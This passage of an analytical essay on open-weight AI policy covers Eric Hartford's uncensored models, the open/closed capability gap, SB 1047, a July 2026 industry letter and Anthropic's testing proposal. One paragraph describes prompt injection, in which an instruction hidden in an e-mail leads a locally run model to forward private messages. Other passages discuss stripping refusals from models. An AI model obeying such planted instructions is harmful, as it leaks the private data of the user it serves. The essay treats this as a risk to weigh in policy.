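Companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and had to stop taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. It still planned to release the weights by 27 July. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that other organisations could then run K3 on their own machines, which would spread the model much further than Moonshot could alone. A company that publishes for commercial reasons may stop if those reasons change.

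### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. He counted from the first day a publicly available closed model matched the open-weight model's score on an index of AI capability to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
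|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

As of 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models. It scored 337, while the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

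Other measures give a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap on its own index has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, put the gap at roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose data outsiders cannot see. This may be because developers can more easily prepare a model for questions that are already public. Raschka adds that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

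Even the widest of these estimates is unfavorable to a country that wants to restrict open weights on its own. If the United States had forbidden American companies to publish their weights, Ergo would not have been available, but anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher. By Raschka's measure, a national ban would therefore have caused no delay. Hartford's prediction holds up well against that kind of law. It applies much less to a restriction that the United States and China both enforced, because very few companies can train a model of this quality, whereas anyone with a workshop could set up a printing press.

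### What he has said about government and catastrophe

Hartford published his first essay on uncensored models in May 2023, and none of his blog posts from then to May 2026 mentions a bill by name. He may have commented on X about particular proposals. His interview with Neil Fox on The AI Revolution covered catastrophic risk, but the published summary omits his answers.

Hartford's blog barely touches the subject. He gave Samantha an awareness that "in a million years, humans will be long extinct but AI will remain", but that line belongs to a fictional character and isn't a forecast of his own. In December 2023 he told users of a new Dolphin model, plainly as a joke, not to put it "in charge of any robot production facilities".

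Hartford comes closest to a position on public policy in his October 2025 essay on DeepSeek. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that security flaws and censorship in the Chinese company's models might endanger developers, consumers and national security. Hartford calls the evaluation a "political hit piece" and accuses the agency of failing to distinguish three situations. If people use DeepSeek's own app, their prompts go to servers in China, which he agrees is a real problem. If they download the weights, nothing leaves their computer. If they use another company's service, their privacy depends on that company.

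Hartford is right that a downloaded model cannot send data anywhere by itself, and he invites readers to check with network monitoring tools. But people increasingly let models act for them, by reading e-mail or running commands. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the evaluators found DeepSeek's most secure model 12 times more likely, on average, than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that would divert it from the user's task. A criminal could hide such an instruction in an e-mail, and a model running at home with access to the inbox might forward private messages. Hartford mentions the finding only briefly, pointing out that the tests were simulations before moving on to the data people send to OpenAI.

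His complaints about method are better. The evaluators compared DeepSeek with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and Hartford asks why they left out Llama, Mistral and older American models. Testing more open models would have helped show how much of the weakness was specific to DeepSeek. He also objects that some of the tests were private, so nobody outside the agency could repeat them.

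In the essay, Hartford does not oppose all government involvement in AI. He sees nothing inherently wrong with promoting American industry, as long as officials don't present it as security research, and he wants "real evidence for security claims". He does not say what a government should do if the evidence is good.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is an example of how a law can affect Hartford without applying to him. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes the version that passed both houses of the state legislature. The bill dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties, the spread of biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It covered models that used a very large amount of computing and cost more than $100 million to train, as well as versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Governor Gavin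 Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Hartford did not write about the bill on his blog, and the arguments of other people who make open models should not be attributed to him. He estimated that retraining the smallest WizardLM would take 26 hours on four A100 chips, or 104 chip-hours. If each chip rented for $4 an hour, the retraining would cost about $416. The bill's threshold for fine-tuning was $10 million, some 24,000 times as much. Hartford has trained bigger models since, but he was setting up refurbished servers in his garage and was not going to spend $10 million on one model.

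SB 1047 would have affected Hartford mainly through the companies whose models he retrains. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, and put suitable safeguards in place. Developers would also have had to take reasonable precautions against "unsafe post-training modifications". Removing refusals is a post-training modification, but a model would not have been unsafe under the bill merely because it had become willing to write erotica.

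For open weights, the assessment before release would probably have mattered most. Late amendments limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", and Meta does not control a copy of Llama on Hartford's server. The duty to build in a shutdown was limited in the same way. According to a California Assembly committee paper, the models that open-source developers downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". But a company deciding whether to publish a model would have known that other people could remove its refusals, so it would have needed good reason to think the model was safe without them. Otherwise it could have left dangerous material out of the training data or withheld the weights.

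Opponents of the bill feared that companies would withhold their models' weights. A week before the session ended, Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at the AI company Stability AI, warned in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that the bill might suppress open releases that researchers and small businesses depend on (Brooks, 2024). The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* accepted that the bill would ban no existing open model, but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open AI near the frontier. Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced the bill, replied that he valued open models and had set the $10 million threshold partly to address their developers' concerns.

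The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported the bill because he thought open models carried a risk of irreversible harm. Kohler quotes him as saying that developers could not address that risk with a "trivial box-checking exercise" such as forbidding illegal activity in their terms of service. The same objection applies to Hartford's model cards, which tell users that they are responsible.

How much the law would have affected Hartford depends on how many base models would have failed the assessment. It would not have affected WizardLM-Uncensored, because the Llama model that he retrained to make it in 2023 was far too cheap to be covered. It might have affected later, larger models. California would also have had trouble enforcing its rules against a company in China, such as Alibaba, and Hartford had already helped to retrain one of Alibaba's models by then.

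### The open letter of July 2026

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American systems at a fraction of the price. The model also led the Trump administration to consider acting against open models. One option was to sanction Chinese labs that it suspected of stealing American research through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

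Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison counted 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, after some hesitation, OpenAI. They argue that organisations with their own copy of a model can control their data, adapt the model to their needs and avoid depending on a single supplier. The Dolphin 3.0 card makes much the same case to businesses. Andreessen Horowitz, which paid for Dolphin's computing, signed the letter, but Quixi AI is not among the signatories.

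The signatories also make a security argument that Hartford's essays mostly lack. They write that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that outside researchers can find faults in an open model that they could not find in a closed one. But they concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse.

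Weights are files, and a copy runs without a connection to the company that made the model or permission from anyone. Within days of a release, people all over the world may have downloaded the files, compressed them to fit smaller computers and trained new versions. These copies would still run if Hugging Face deleted the original page, and the developer could not make anyone switch to a safer model it published later.

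Hartford's claim is therefore strongest for models that are already public, because no law passed now could recover every copy of Llama. The same fact counts against him for unreleased models, since a company that publishes a dangerous model cannot recall it.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after the letter's date, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Hartford would presumably agree with him on this point.

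Amodei proposed instead that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety tests before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. He rejected the signatories' assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when everything goes well.

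Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". He believes that Chinese labs could not stay within a few months of American ones without exported chips and distillation. If he is right, the small gap that supports Hartford's prediction is partly a result of American policy, and could widen even without a ban on open weights.

Distillation is an awkward subject for Hartford, whose team built the Dolphin dataset from millions of answers by OpenAI's models. In a November 2024 post about OpenAI's terms of use, Hartford noted that customers may not use its answers to develop competing models. He argued that this binds only the customer who generated the answers, so anyone who later receives the data may train on it. His argument rests on a contract, and a government could write a law that also binds later recipients. However, Amodei's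 target is large operations backed by an authoritarian state, which Dolphin does not resemble.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if open ones became harder to release. Critics, including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. That commercial interest may explain Anthropic's view, but it doesn't show that the tests are a bad idea.

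If a model fails the tests, a closed lab could add filters, watch for misuse and try again, but the developer of an open model has fewer options because users can remove most safeguards. Amodei hopes new training methods will make open models safer and says the tests should settle how risky they are. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, calls his statement ambiguous, since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that forecast is right, a mandatory test might block the best open models without any law banning them. *Open-weight models*, an Epoch AI summary dated October 2026, reports that an open model had already turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates.

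### What Hartford could say to a testing rule

Hartford can answer with the inevitability argument if China refuses to take part in testing. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, and hopes China would cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Without China, an American rule would hold back models like Ergo while Kimi remained available. If China did cooperate, Hartford would need a different argument, because the two governments together could prevent most of the releases he depends on.

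He could also ask who designs the tests. His complaint about NIST's private benchmarks would apply here too, and he might accept a rule that let outsiders repeat the results, though he has never said so. Publishing the tests in full would be risky, since a detailed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could itself help someone build one.

Astral Codex Ten offers a better argument for leaving open weights alone for now. The blogger expects early misuse to do limited damage and governments to react strongly. AI would probably make a biological attack twice as deadly before it made one a thousand times as deadly, so there should be a warning. In the meantime, people would keep the benefit of AI that they own outright, which is close to what Hartford wants. But the argument relies on governments being able to restrict open weights later, and Hartford told Thompson that nobody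 could. The blogger also admits that biological attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so a mild attack might not come before a severe one. And a ban after the first disaster would leave every model already published in circulation.
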